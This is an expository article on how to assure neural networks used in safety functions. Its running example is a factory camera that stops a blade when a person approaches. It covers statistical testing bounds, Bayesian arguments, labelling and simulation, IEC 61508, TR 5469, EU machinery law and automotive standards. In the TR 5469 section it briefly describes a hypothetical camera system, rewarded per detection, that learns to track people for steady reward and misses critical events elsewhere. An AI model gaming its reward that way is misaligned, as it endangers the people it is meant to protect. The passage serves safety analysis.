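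An Analog Devices engineer says the 2010 edition still uses the lower end, and suggests the committee may have meant to allow the component under test a tenth of the safety function's failure budget because it is only part of that function. That would suit the camera's network, which shares its budget with a switch and a brake. The engineer also notes that ISO 26262 requires only 70% confidence, which reduces the testing needed for a rate of 10⁻⁷ from 30 million hours to 12 million.

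The test hours can be spread across several copies. About 340 cameras running for a year accumulate 3 million hours, enough for SIL 2 by the formula, while SIL 4 would take about 34,000 cameras over the same period. IEC allows engineers to add up hours from different sites if every site runs the identical version, the operational profiles are similar, and there is an effective system for reporting failures.

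Few companies have such records. *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, a 2013 message to a mailing list of system safety specialists, reports a general feeling that companies are unlikely to have enough good data even for SIL 2. The standard nevertheless encourages statistical testing most strongly at SIL 4, where it is hardest. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the software part of the IEC standard highly recommends it for validation at that level, although part 7 states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

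### When the hours count

The formula assumes that the test inputs follow the operational profile, that the trials are independent and that the testers notice every failure. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that the profile in a new application must be identical to the old one, not merely similar. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches a program into a maintenance mode, in which it shows its internal data instead of doing its normal job. The maker's records of normal use would not include that combination, so if it occasionally occurs in a new application, the program will fail there despite its clean record.

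They also describe software whose developers had deliberately avoided any dependence on satellite positioning. When the assessors jammed the satellite signals, the software soon stopped working as intended. A network's dependence on its surroundings can be just as hard to foresee.

Ladkin doubts that anyone can meet these conditions for an operating system. Its behaviour depends on everything that has happened since it started up, so one trial runs from start-up to shutdown, and probably no two trials have ever had the same inputs. Ladkin concludes that future use would have to reproduce exactly the sequences in the log. That requirement is too strict, since a polling company can estimate how a country will vote without interviewing every voter. Engineers have to show that future inputs come from the same distribution as the logged ones, which is still difficult.

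Ladkin thinks the method can work for some nuclear plant protection systems, which return to the same starting state after each demand. If the camera's software clears its memory whenever a person leaves, each entry can likewise count as one trial.

It is harder to notice every failure with a camera in service. When the network misses a person and nobody gets hurt, it logs an empty scene, so years without an accident may include many misses that nobody recorded.

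### Why testing alone cannot reach the highest levels

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli consider a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing in ten hours of operation. It would run for 10¹⁰ hours on average before failing, so testers could expect to wait 1.14 million years for one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli call a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour "ultrareliability", a range that covers SIL 3 and SIL 4 in continuous use.

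They also examined reliability growth models, which predict a program's failure rate from how it improved as programmers removed faults. In one experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. At ten inputs a second, the ten-hour target requires a failure probability of at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach this, and the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

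*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between the system's 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the faults that remain rarely cause failures. In one set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

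A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to regain confidence except a long run without failures after the repair. Retraining a network can introduce new faults too, so confidence in the retrained network has to be regained the same way.

They conclude that no method then available could validate such high dependability in systems with complex software, even if engineers combined several kinds of evidence. They still think the targets are meaningful. A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour amounts to roughly a one-in-ten chance of such a failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, which is a reasonable requirement for one critical system among many.

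They also think it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical targets when everything else in the system has them. Ladkin and Littlewood agree. They argue that software inherits a reliability requirement from the safety function it serves, although they know of very few cases where anyone has shown that the software meets it. By that argument, ordinary software needs a share of the failure budget as much as a learned model does.

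*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the 3/n bound to automated cars. Road accidents in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

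A fleet of 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in about six and a half weeks, provided the software stayed the same throughout. At 25 miles an hour, the death rate with human drivers is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, within the SIL 2 band. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about 4 million miles without an injury would support the corresponding claim about injuries.

### Letting earlier evidence shorten the test

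Bayesian statistics combines a test result with a prior, a probability distribution describing what someone believed about the failure rate before the test. With a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, one can conclude little from a test without failures. After t hours without failure, the probability of another s hours without failure is t/(t + s), so a year without failure gives only a 50% chance of another. A more favourable prior reduces the testing needed, but an assessor can rarely justify a complete distribution.

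Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor for much less. Suppose that, after reviewing the camera's development and earlier trials, the assessor is 90% confident that the network misses no more than 1 person in 10,000. Many distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leaves the least confidence after a successful test. That distribution places the 90% at exactly 0.0001, the highest miss rate that the statement allows. It places the other 10% just above the limit of 0.0011, where the network fails to meet the claim but has the best chance of passing the test anyway. After n entries without a miss, the assessor's confidence that the miss rate is no more than 0.0011 is at least

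0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ ÷ (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.9989ⁿ)

This reaches 95% after about 750 entries, compared with 2,700 without the prior. The saving depends heavily on the assessor's initial confidence:

| Prior confidence that the network misses at most 1 person in 10,000 | Entries without a miss needed for 95% confidence in the limit of 0.0011 |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 2,940 |
| 80% | about 1,560 |
| 90% | about 750 |
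| 94% | about 190 |
| 95% | none |

Small differences in the assessor's judgement greatly change the amount of testing needed. An assessor who moves from 90% to 95% confidence no longer needs a test, because the prior alone supports the claim. At 50%, the test is longer than it would be without a prior, because the method puts all the remaining probability just above the limit, where a bad network is hardest to tell from a good one. If the assessor is 90% confident only that the miss rate is at most 0.0005, rather than 0.0001, the test needs about 1,250 entries.

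A single miss during the test reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, because the assessor's statement allows the whole 90% probability to lie at a miss rate of exactly zero, which the miss would rule out. To continue, the assessor would also have to state the lowest miss rate a real network could plausibly have.

The 90% is hard to justify. Ladkin and Littlewood mention research that combines test results with evidence that a program has no faults. Having no faults is plausible for a short program that programmers have proved correct, but a network that enters service with known errors certainly has faults. Its prior must come from other evidence, such as tests of the same version at similar sites, and the assessor cannot count those results again as part of the new test.

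### From frames to hours

A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. Butler and Finelli convert a requirement per hour into one per input by dividing by the number of inputs. If every missed frame were dangerous, one dangerous failure in a million hours would therefore allow

10⁻⁶ ÷ 108,000 ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹² per frame

or about 1 frame in 100 billion. To show this, testers would need some 320 billion independent frames without a miss, which the camera would take 3 million hours to record. Counting frames instead of hours therefore makes the number of trials look impressive but leaves the test as long as before.

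One missed frame is seldom dangerous, because the camera takes another a thirtieth of a second later. Suppose the switch and brake need 0.7 seconds of the one second allowed for stopping the blade. The network then has 0.3 seconds, or nine frames, and someone is in danger only if it misses the person in all nine. The probability of this depends on how the misses cluster. If a network misses the person in 0.2% of frames and its misses are independent, it will miss nine in a row with a probability of 0.002⁹, or about 5 × 10⁻²⁵. If instead it misses 2 people in every 1,000 in every frame, because of their dark jackets, and always detects everyone else, the probability is 0.002. A test that counts single frames would give the same 0.2% miss rate in both cases.

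Real misses cluster because consecutive frames are so similar. Someone walking at 1.5 metres a second moves 5 centimetres between frames, so the jacket, the lighting and the background hardly change. Suppose 10,000 test pictures come from 100 entries, with 100 frames each, and the network makes no mistakes. The upper limit on the miss rate is then 0.0003 if pictures are counted and 0.03 if entries are counted. The higher figure is safer for a claim about people. Even entries are not independent if the same five colleagues walk past the camera all day in the same clothes.

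If entries are the unit, the hourly failure rate is the number of entries per hour multiplied by the probability that the network misses a dangerous run of frames during an entry. At ten entries an hour, a limit of 10⁻⁶ failures per hour allows a probability of 10⁻⁷ per entry. Testers would need 30 million entries, which would again take 3 million hours at the normal pace. They save time only if they can stage entries faster than entries occur in use.

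Rare demands therefore make testing much easier. If testing an input always takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time before a failure in Butler and Finelli's example falls from 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second to 1.3 years for one that receives one input a day. They warn that systems with infrequent inputs usually take longer to process each one, and that checking the answer may take longer still.

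### Sampling groups of pictures

Testers might instead try to cover the range of possible inputs. For a shutdown system that depends on two measurements, IEC calculates that checking the thresholds to an accuracy of 1% takes 10,000 evenly spaced tests (100 × 100). Each further measurement multiplies that number by 100, so a picture of 10 by 10 grey pixels, where each pixel is a measurement, would need 10²⁰⁰ tests.

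In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) mathematically analyse the layers of a trained network to divide all possible pictures into a smaller set of classes. They then use statistical tests to estimate the remaining probability of error, with an upper confidence limit. They apply the method to a camera that detects obstacles in front of driverless freight trains. They assign a probability to the errors even though they call them systematic.

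The number of tests needed to cover every class depends on the number of classes. Annex D contains a calculation for a program with 4,000 properties to check, each equally likely to come up in a test. After 75,000 independent tests, the probability that at least one property remains untested is about 3 in 100,000. However, classes of pictures are unlikely to be equally common, and rare ones take many more tests to appear. A correct answer on one picture also does not prove that the network is right about every picture in that class.

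Peleska and colleagues conclude that obstacle detection for trains travelling at up to 120 kilometres an hour can achieve a hazard rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, the limit they use for SIL 3. That rate is for several redundant channels combined, which fail independently, so no single network has to reach it.

### Wrong labels

Test results can be no more accurate than the labels that define the right answers. If a labeller marks an empty scene as containing a person, a correct network appears to miss someone. With one such mistake in every 1,000 scenes, a perfect network would seem to fail about three times in 2,700 scenes. Testers can recheck each apparent miss and correct the label if it is wrong, but they must then also look for labelling mistakes that hide real misses.

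The opposite mistake, overlooking a person who is present, is more dangerous because it can hide the network's misses. If labellers overlook 1 person in 10,000, perhaps someone crouching in deep shadow, and the network misses only those people, the measured miss rate is zero when the true rate is 0.0001. Unless the testers have evidence that the network detects people whom the labellers overlook, they cannot support a claimed miss rate below 0.0001, however many pictures with labels of the same quality they add.

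Staged entries avoid this problem because the testers know when someone is there. In ordinary operation, a pressure-sensitive floor could provide a separate record, as long as it does not fail in the same situations as the camera.

### What simulation can add

In a simulation, the computer places each person in the scene, so every label is correct. Tests can also run faster than real time. A thousand computers, each running at ten times normal speed, would complete 3 million simulated hours in 300 hours.

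The resulting bound applies to the simulated factory. For process simulation in general, IEC requires inputs equivalent to those that will exist in the installed equipment. Suppose that 1 real entry in 10,000 involves steam or reflective clothing that the simulator cannot reproduce. The network might miss the person in every such entry, so simulation alone cannot support a claim that the miss rate is below 0.0001. Testers would have to test the network on such entries in the real factory.

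Simulation is better at finding errors, because testers can generate as many hard inputs as they like. In the two-factory example, where all the errors fall on hard inputs, testers drawing inputs at random in the first factory would see one error per 100,000 inputs on average. If they simulated only hard inputs, they would see one per 100. They could then multiply that rate by each factory's share of hard inputs to predict the tenfold rise in the error rate at the second factory before anyone installed the camera there.

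Testers who concentrate on hard cases still need to test ordinary ones. Suppose they want to show that a new version errs on fewer than 1 input in 100,000 in the first factory, and they allot half of that error rate to hard inputs and half to ordinary ones. Only 1 input in 1,000 is hard there, so the network may err on 1 in 200 hard inputs, and showing that it meets this limit takes about 600 hard inputs without an error. It may err on only about 1 in 200,000 ordinary inputs, which takes about 600,000 ordinary inputs without an error to show.

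## What the general functional safety standards permit

A company that has thoroughly tested the neural network in its camera must still persuade an assessor to accept the results, and assessors work from published standards. Committees of engineers agree on the wording, so the standards show what the profession will accept. The IEC's current rules for software date from 2010, a few years before neural networks became the dominant method of image recognition, and they contain very little about AI.

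### One row in a table

The software part of IEC 61508, now in its second edition (IEC, 2010), has tables that grade development techniques for each SIL as highly recommended, recommended or not recommended, or make no recommendation. Table A.2 covers software architecture, the stage at which developers decide how a program will detect and handle faults. It lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction", making no recommendation at SIL 1 and grading the technique "not recommended" from SIL 2 to SIL 4.

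A developer may use a technique graded "not recommended", but should explain the reasons during safety planning and agree them with the assessor. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique should also explain why. The assessor can refuse, so a developer who relies on a "not recommended" technique risks building a system that the assessor will not approve.

Braband and Schäbe read the row as covering only AI that corrects faults, not a safety function that a model has learned. The context supports their reading, since the surrounding rows list ways to detect faults and recover from them, and the standard's overview of techniques describes AI that forecasts faults from trends and assists with maintenance. The camera's network recognises people and corrects no faults, so the row does not apply to it.

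This reading gives the camera's developers only limited help, because they still have to meet all the other software requirements, many of which assume that somebody wrote the program. In branch testing, for example, a few pictures may be enough to run every branch, because the compiled code of a typical image network performs the same multiplications and additions on every picture. The developers would then have complete branch coverage without knowing whether the network recognises a kneeling mechanic. According to the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (Bureau of Indian Standards edition), testing ordinary software is efficient because the structure of the program corresponds to some degree to the structure of the problem, but most models built from data lack this correspondence.

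*Locks for the use of IEC 61508 to ML Safety-Critical Applications*, a paper about the process industry and machinery, concludes that the standard does not suit complex machine-learning algorithms. It proposes a new safety life cycle, a minimum level of explainability, and evidence of robustness from formal verification and testing. In *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee of the US National Academies also doubts that code analysis, model checking and requirements tracing will be enough for learned components. The committee points out that nobody has a clear way to specify formally that a picture contains a car. Formal methods can certify a network against some small changes to its input, but they do not scale to large networks, so developers have to rely on testing.

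### How TR 5469 sorts uses and technologies

In January 2024, ISO and IEC published TR 5469, which offers guidance but imposes no requirements. However, Ladkin observes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024) that courts and other outside bodies treat even IEC guidance as a sign of how the profession thinks things should be done.

The committee behind the technical report considers AI inside a safety function, ordinary safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools that help engineers to develop safety functions. It sorts these cases by how engineers use the AI and by how well they can assure the technology. There are six usage levels, shown here with examples from the factory:

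| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Belongs to the safety system and can make decisions automatically | The network that decides whether to stop the blade |
| A2 | Belongs to the safety system but cannot make decisions automatically | A network that warns a technician about a dirty lens |
| B1 | Helps only during development, with a function that can decide automatically | A program that writes code for the stop decision |
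| B2 | Helps only during development, with a function that cannot decide automatically | A program that writes code for a diagnostic display |
| C | Lies outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A learned work schedule that changes how often people approach the machine |
| D | Lies outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because of strict separation | A network on an isolated computer that counts finished parts |

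The boundaries depend on the design. If nobody would notice a dirty lens without the warning, the diagnostic network matters more to safety, and the committee notes that the evaluation may change.

The other scale has three technology classes. In class I, engineers can develop and review the technology with existing functional safety standards. In class II, those standards cover only part of what the technology needs, but engineers can identify further requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. In class III, the existing standards are not enough and engineers know of no methods that would fill the gap. The committee combines the two scales as follows:

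| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2, C | Existing standards | An appropriate set of requirements, from existing concepts and additional measures | No adequate methods known in 2024 |
| D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

The table does not mention SILs, so a developer cannot tell from it whether a class II model is good enough for SIL 3 or only for SIL 1. Its entries are also identical for five of the six usage levels. The committee expects the appropriate requirements to differ between levels but leaves developers to work them out from the literature that the technical report reviews. For class III, the table sets the same restrictions for the work schedule as for the camera, although level C includes AI whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable.

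The class III column also conflicts with a later passage on statistical evaluation, where the committee writes that engineers consider such statistics when they justify class II and class III technologies. If statistics can help justify a class III model, engineers have at least one relevant method, even if it is not sufficient alone.

### Learning only before use

Notes to the table allow AI at levels A1 to C to learn only during development. Only AI at level D may keep learning in use. The committee reasons that a model that keeps changing gradually moves away from the behaviour engineers tested. The committee also describes a camera system that is rewarded for each person it detects. The system might learn to follow people with its sensors to earn a steady reward, and so miss critical events elsewhere.

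A frozen network cannot adapt when its surroundings change. The pictures may change, for instance when someone replaces the lamps or the camera's sensor (data drift). The right answer may also change while the pictures stay the same (concept drift). Suppose the company speeds up the machine so that the blade takes two seconds to stop instead of one. A person walking at 1.5 metres a second covers three metres in that time, so the two-metre limit is now too short, even though the network applies it as accurately as before. Somebody has to notice the change, set a new limit and have the system assessed again.

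The technical report is not entirely consistent about this restriction. Its discussion of automation recommends only that engineers consider "very carefully" any system that changes its own behaviour before using it at levels A to C. The notes to the table are clearer and fit the evidence on testing better, since each version of a network needs new tests.

### Classifying the camera

The network's output alone determines whether the switch receives a signal, so its usage level is A1 and its developers must freeze the parameters before installation.

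Next they divide the camera's computer system into elements, which may belong to different classes. The processor is at the lowest level and fails at random, like other hardware. For example, a brief electrical disturbance might alter a stored parameter. Engineers can simulate such errors by deliberately changing parameters, then count how often the result is dangerous. According to research the committee cites, deep networks are not very vulnerable to these errors.

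The layer above the processor consists of the compiled program, the libraries it calls and the tools that translated the network into machine code. This software has an exact specification, because the network's design determines which numbers it must multiply and add. If a library multiplies two matrices wrongly, a tester can prove it by calculating the product another way. The compiled code therefore belongs to class I, and the developers can apply IEC 61508's software requirements to it.

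The parameters need separate treatment because a correct program will still miss the mechanic if the parameters are poor. The committee asks whether engineers can understand them. If engineers chose the parameters by hand, as in a simple linear formula, an assessor can review the knowledge behind them, so the model belongs to class I. A model fitted to data can also belong to class I if engineers can analyse and verify it afterwards. The decision tree that Mattiuzzo and colleagues accepted for the die-casting plant appears to meet this condition, although the committee warns that trees in real applications quickly become too complex to understand. The camera's trained model belongs to class II or III because nobody can check the meaning of the millions of parameters in an image network.

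To choose between classes II and III, the developers list the properties that the model needs for this safety function and look for a suitable method to establish each one. The model belongs to class II if they find methods for all of them, and to class III if an essential property has none. The class can therefore depend on the site as well as the network. Behind the fence, where a few technicians enter in company overalls under constant lighting, the developers may be able to list and test the important variations, so the network could be class II. The same network could be class III in an open yard with visitors, rain and low sun, where they may have no way to show that their pictures cover enough of what the camera will encounter.

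Better explanations could in theory move a network into class I, but only if engineers came to understand its behaviour completely. If they discover only what the middle layers respond to, unexplained processing in the other layers can still produce a dangerous answer.

### Building an argument in three stages

For models that existing standards do not fully cover, the committee proposes a "three-stage realization principle". In the first stage, developers acquire data. In the second, they derive knowledge from the data and from human expertise, which includes training the network. In the third, the system processes new inputs and generates outputs. For each stage, developers define the properties they want, break them down into topics, choose methods for each topic and set criteria for accepting the results.

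For the camera, part of such a plan might look like this:

| Stage | Desired property | Method | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | The pictures represent the people who enter | Compare them with a record of real entries | Every recorded pose and type of clothing appears in at least 600 pictures |
| Knowledge induction | The network responds to people and not to the background | Test it with the same people in front of new backgrounds | No more misses than with familiar backgrounds |
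| Processing | The system notices unfamiliar conditions | Compare each new picture with the training data | The machine stops when lighting falls outside the tested range |

The developers must then make an overall argument that connects these criteria to a general principle for accepting risk, such as reducing it as low as reasonably practicable. This is the hardest step in the plan because they must explain why 600 pictures are sufficient for a function that may fail on no more than one entry in 500.

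The committee gives more detail about the test data, which must answer four questions derived from the hazard analysis:

- Does the data set include every safety-relevant scenario, such as a person entering to clear a blockage?
- Do the pictures of each scenario cover all reasonable variations, including someone who kneels or carries a large box?
- Are there enough pictures, and are they diverse enough?
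- Do the results stay the same under changes that people would consider irrelevant, such as a slightly different camera angle?

The second question can lead to a great deal of work. If the developers distinguish six kinds of clothing, five poses, four kinds of lighting and three degrees of obstruction, there are 360 combinations (6 × 5 × 4 × 3). The committee suggests combinatorial testing, a technique from ordinary software. With this technique, 30 well-chosen scenes are enough to include every pair of conditions at least once, such as every pose in every kind of clothing. But those scenes may leave out a combination of three conditions, such as a kneeling person in a dark jacket in deep shadow.

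Thirty scenes are also too few to establish a failure rate. Testers need about 2,700 entries without a miss to show that the network meets the fenced machine's limit of 0.0011. To show this separately for each of the 360 combinations, they would need about 970,000 entries, or almost two years of testing at one entry a minute, day and night. The SIL target applies to the average over all demands, so it does not require separate tests of each combination.

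The committee accepts statistical evidence for learned components. It proposes that engineers test a person-detection function on a large database, choosing the database's size and coverage based on the target failure rate and the confidence they need. It concedes that this gives no hard upper bound on the error rate and that the test data must resemble the data in use. The rules for ordinary software rely on process alone, but for learned components the committee wants both process measures and statistics. In practice, this comes close to Braband and Schäbe's proposal, although the committee does not tell developers to add the network's error rate to that of the hardware.

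One piece of its statistical advice needs care. The committee considers it appropriate to include rare but harmful events in the data more often than they really occur, in proportion to their risk. Suppose that people crouch in 1% of real entries but in 20% of test entries, and that the network misses 2% of crouching people and 0.01% of everyone else. It will miss about 0.41% of people in the test, well above the limit of 0.11%. Its miss rate in the factory is only about 0.03%:

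0.01 × 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0003

As with simulated hard inputs, developers must weight the results by the real proportions before comparing them with a SIL target.

### Does the scheme fit the risk and the technology?

André Steimers and Thomas Bömer of Germany's Institute for Occupational Safety and Health criticised both scales while the technical report was still a draft. Their article, *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, was published by KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation. They object that the usage levels account for how AI can influence a safety function, but not for the actual risk from the whole system and its application. If the company replaced the blade with a soft brush, the network would still be at level A1.

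Risk does enter the assessment through the hazard analysis, which would probably assign the machine with the brush a lower SIL or none at all. But the technical report doesn't clearly link that SIL to the amount of evidence needed for a class II model. The committee recommends planning verification according to the required level of functional safety, but gives no scale in that passage. An annex extends the usual measures against systematic failures to AI, but only as an optional example, whereas IEC 61508's tables for ordinary software are binding.

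Steimers and Bömer also object that the technology classes depend only on compliance with existing or future safety standards, not on features of the technology itself. They add that the technical report was written because existing standards did not deal with AI. They would rather start from the report's chapter on properties and risk factors, such as explainability and the complexity of the environment.

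A note in the published version describes those factors as highly relevant to the classification, but the class definitions do not use them. The entry for class I is therefore close to circular, since engineers may apply existing standards to any technology that they can develop with existing standards. The definitions also contain no measurable feature that would settle a disagreement between two assessors about whether the camera's network belongs to class II or class III. The assessors can still compare lists of properties and methods to see where they disagree.

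Ladkin has a different objection, that the technical report's description of an AI system does not fit adaptive control. The main example is a modified F-15 fighter that NASA flew in the early 2000s. A neural network adjusted the commands to the aircraft's control surfaces so that the pilot could fly normally even after some surfaces had stopped working. As Ladkin reads it, the report divides an AI system into a model that holds knowledge and a conventional algorithm that queries the model to produce an output such as a prediction. In the F-15, the controller contains the network and sends commands directly to the actuators. A wrong command can cause harm at once, so Ladkin finds it implausible that engineers could treat such a controller like an ordinary software library.

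Part of this objection depends on wording that differs from the published text. Ladkin quotes "algorithm" and "model", but the published report uses "AI model" and "parameters" respectively. The knowledge is in the parameters, and the model uses them to compute an output. A network that controls an aircraft fits this description, because its output can be a command or a prediction. Ladkin also acknowledges that a prediction is only one example of an output.

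The objection is stronger for feedback, because a controller's commands change the aircraft's motion, which changes the inputs the controller receives next. The committee notes that its three-stage diagram omits such feedback loops. If the controller also keeps learning in flight, the table rules it out at levels A to C and gives no method for assessing it. The camera largely avoids both problems, because its network is frozen and its decisions have little effect on who walks up to the machine.

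Ladkin proposes to judge such models by whether they are precise, accurate and traceable. To make the question "is a person within two metres?" precise, someone has to decide whether it includes a hand that reaches across the line while the rest of the body stays outside. An accurate model's answers agree with the real world. A traceable model can also produce a chain of reasoning to justify its answer, such as the outline of the body it has found. For a model that answers queries, Ladkin thinks it is enough to know which queries will arise and be able to argue that the model is accurate on them. This test would be clearer than membership of a class, but the developers would need the same evidence about the network's future inputs.

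### The third edition of IEC 61508

When Steimers and Bömer wrote their article, the committee revising IEC 61508 had no plans to cover AI. That had changed by February 2025, when the IEC circulated a draft of Part 1, the general requirements, for a vote. The draft adopts the three technology classes under the name "software technology classes". The standard would apply to class I, and to class II only together with additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification that is to follow TR 5469. For class III, the draft provides only that the SIL concept can apply to the hardware that runs the software. Even a class II network that met every requirement would have no SIL of its own, because the draft gives no final SIL statement for part of a safety function.

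The scope clause in the IEC's draft of Part 3, on software, is worded differently. It states that the part "does apply" to class I, then lists classes II and III after a semicolon, without a verb. The clause could mean that the software requirements apply to all three classes, or it could be what remains of a sentence that excluded the last two. An editing mistake is more likely than a deliberate extension, because the broader reading would include technologies for which TR 5469 lists no adequate methods. Part 1 contains a similar mistake. One of the definition numbers it cites for the classes is assigned in the IEC's draft of Part 4 to a method of checking software tools.

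The final text of Part 3, the software part, reached the IEC's approval stage on 1 June 2026, and voting on Parts 1 and 3 closed on 13 November. The IEC's summary of Part 1 still lists a clarification about AI among the main changes and refers readers to external guidance. Its list of main changes for Part 3 does not mention AI, and neither summary makes clear how the final text treats class III.

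The Part 3 list does mention guidance on "data driven systems", but the standard uses this term in an older sense than machine learning, for systems that engineers configure with application data. The IEC's 2025 draft has an annex on them. A typical case would be a railway control program adapted to each station with a table of its tracks. An engineer can check each entry in that table against a plan of the station, but no comparable document exists for checking a neural network's parameters.

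Two other changes could matter more to the camera's developers. The new edition adds requirements for regression testing, which suits retrained networks because it repeats earlier tests after a change to check that everything still works. It also adds requirements for software tools used during development. The program that trains a network resembles such a tool, since a fault in it could spoil the parameters without leaving any error in the camera's own code.

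The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date for the third edition. Until then the 2010 edition remains current, and developers who use a neural network have to agree their approach with an assessor, using TR 5469 as guidance.

TS 22440 is also unfinished. According to BSI's description of the series, it will apply to all types of AI unless it states otherwise, with particular detail on machine learning. The first part will contain requirements, which the German standards body DIN describes as intended for use with the applicable functional safety standards. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes the second part as guidance. Serbia's standards institute lists the third part, which gives examples of application, as still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. If the third edition keeps the draft's wording and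 comes out before TS 22440, developers of class II components will have to meet unpublished requirements.

### Machinery law in the European Union

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but a company that sells the camera in the European Union must comply with machinery law. The EU adopted Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 in June 2023. A correction published the following month set 20 January 2027 as the date the regulation replaces the Machinery Directive.

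Under the regulation, a manufacturer may not certify on its own authority safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. A notified body, an independent organisation that a national government has authorised, must take part in the assessment. The same rule applies to safety systems of this kind that a manufacturer builds into a machine and does not sell separately.

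The regulation also prohibits control systems with self-evolving behaviour from making a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. It must be possible to correct the machine at all times so that it remains safe. Manufacturers must ensure that software-based safety systems can record data about their safety-related decisions, and that the data remain available for a year.

It is less clear whether a frozen network has "self-evolving behaviour". On a narrow reading, the phrase covers only components that keep changing in use, which excludes the camera's network. On a broad reading, it also covers behaviour that evolved during training. The narrow reading would have an odd result, because the components that must go to a notified body would be those that keep learning, and TR 5469 offers no accepted route for them at levels A to C.

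For the camera, the two readings may differ little in practice at first. The regulation lists devices that detect people separately, and their manufacturers may certify them without a notified body only if they follow harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the relevant safety requirements. A harmonised standard is formally recognised by the EU as a way to comply with its law. Without a harmonised standard that covers neural networks, the camera's manufacturer would need a notified body under either reading.

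## What the road vehicle standards add for learned functions

A car's pedestrian detector can miss a person even when its camera, computer and program all work as designed. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour but excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems. It defines malfunctioning behaviour as failure or unintended behaviour with respect to the design intent, so a missed pedestrian could arguably count. But its methods help engineers find broken parts and programming mistakes, and the detector may have neither.

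The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has since published two documents that deal with this gap. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in vehicles. ISO can issue a PAS, or publicly available specification, more quickly than a full standard.

### How many software methods carry over

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examines the 75 software development techniques in the standard's first edition. Of these, 34 apply to individual software units, where the paper assumes developers would use machine learning. Some of the 34 work unchanged on a learned component, such as testing inputs at the edges of their permitted range. Testers can also inject faults, for example by breaking links in a network or changing its weights at random. Other techniques need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which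 colleagues step through a program together. About 40% of the 34, or roughly 14, do not apply because they concern how people write code, such as the rule against using the same variable name for several purposes.

Many of the techniques that work unchanged are highly recommended, but mostly at the lower automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs). Salay and colleagues suggest that the standard state each technique's purpose and let developers choose an accepted way to achieve it. They also propose partial specifications. For example, nobody can fully define what a pedestrian looks like, but a rule that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall would remove some false detections. For high ASILs, they doubt that better training data alone could lower the error rate enough, so they want the surrounding design to tolerate the network's errors.

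A follow-up by Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, assessed every requirement in Part 6, the software part, and counted 83 methods. They traced most of the difficulty to two obstacles: learned functions often lack a complete specification, and people often cannot interpret the trained model. To measure the effect of each obstacle at a given ASIL, they calculated

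S = (total weight of the methods that still apply) ÷ (total weight of all the methods)

where a highly recommended method has a weight of 2 and a recommended one a weight of 1. They then averaged S over the four ASILs:

| Condition | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the model | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the model | 26% | 97% |

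Testing a model is hardly any more difficult when nobody can interpret it, because a tester needs only inputs and the right answers. Verification, however, includes inspecting the design, which is much harder when nobody understands it.

A pedestrian detector usually lacks both a specification and interpretability. The table omits that combination, but its figures give bounds. The missing specification removes 48% of the testing methods by weight and the lack of interpretability removes 3%, so between 49% and 52% remain. For verification, between 0% and 26% remain. These percentages measure how much of the standard developers can still follow rather than safety, since losing a naming rule matters far less than losing the ability to check a design against its requirements.

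The committee behind ISO's PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), later took up the same task. An annex to the specification analyses the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning, and the August draft lists tailoring for that standard's Part 4, on system development, and Part 6. The annex is informative, meaning that developers can choose whether to use it.

### Harm without a fault

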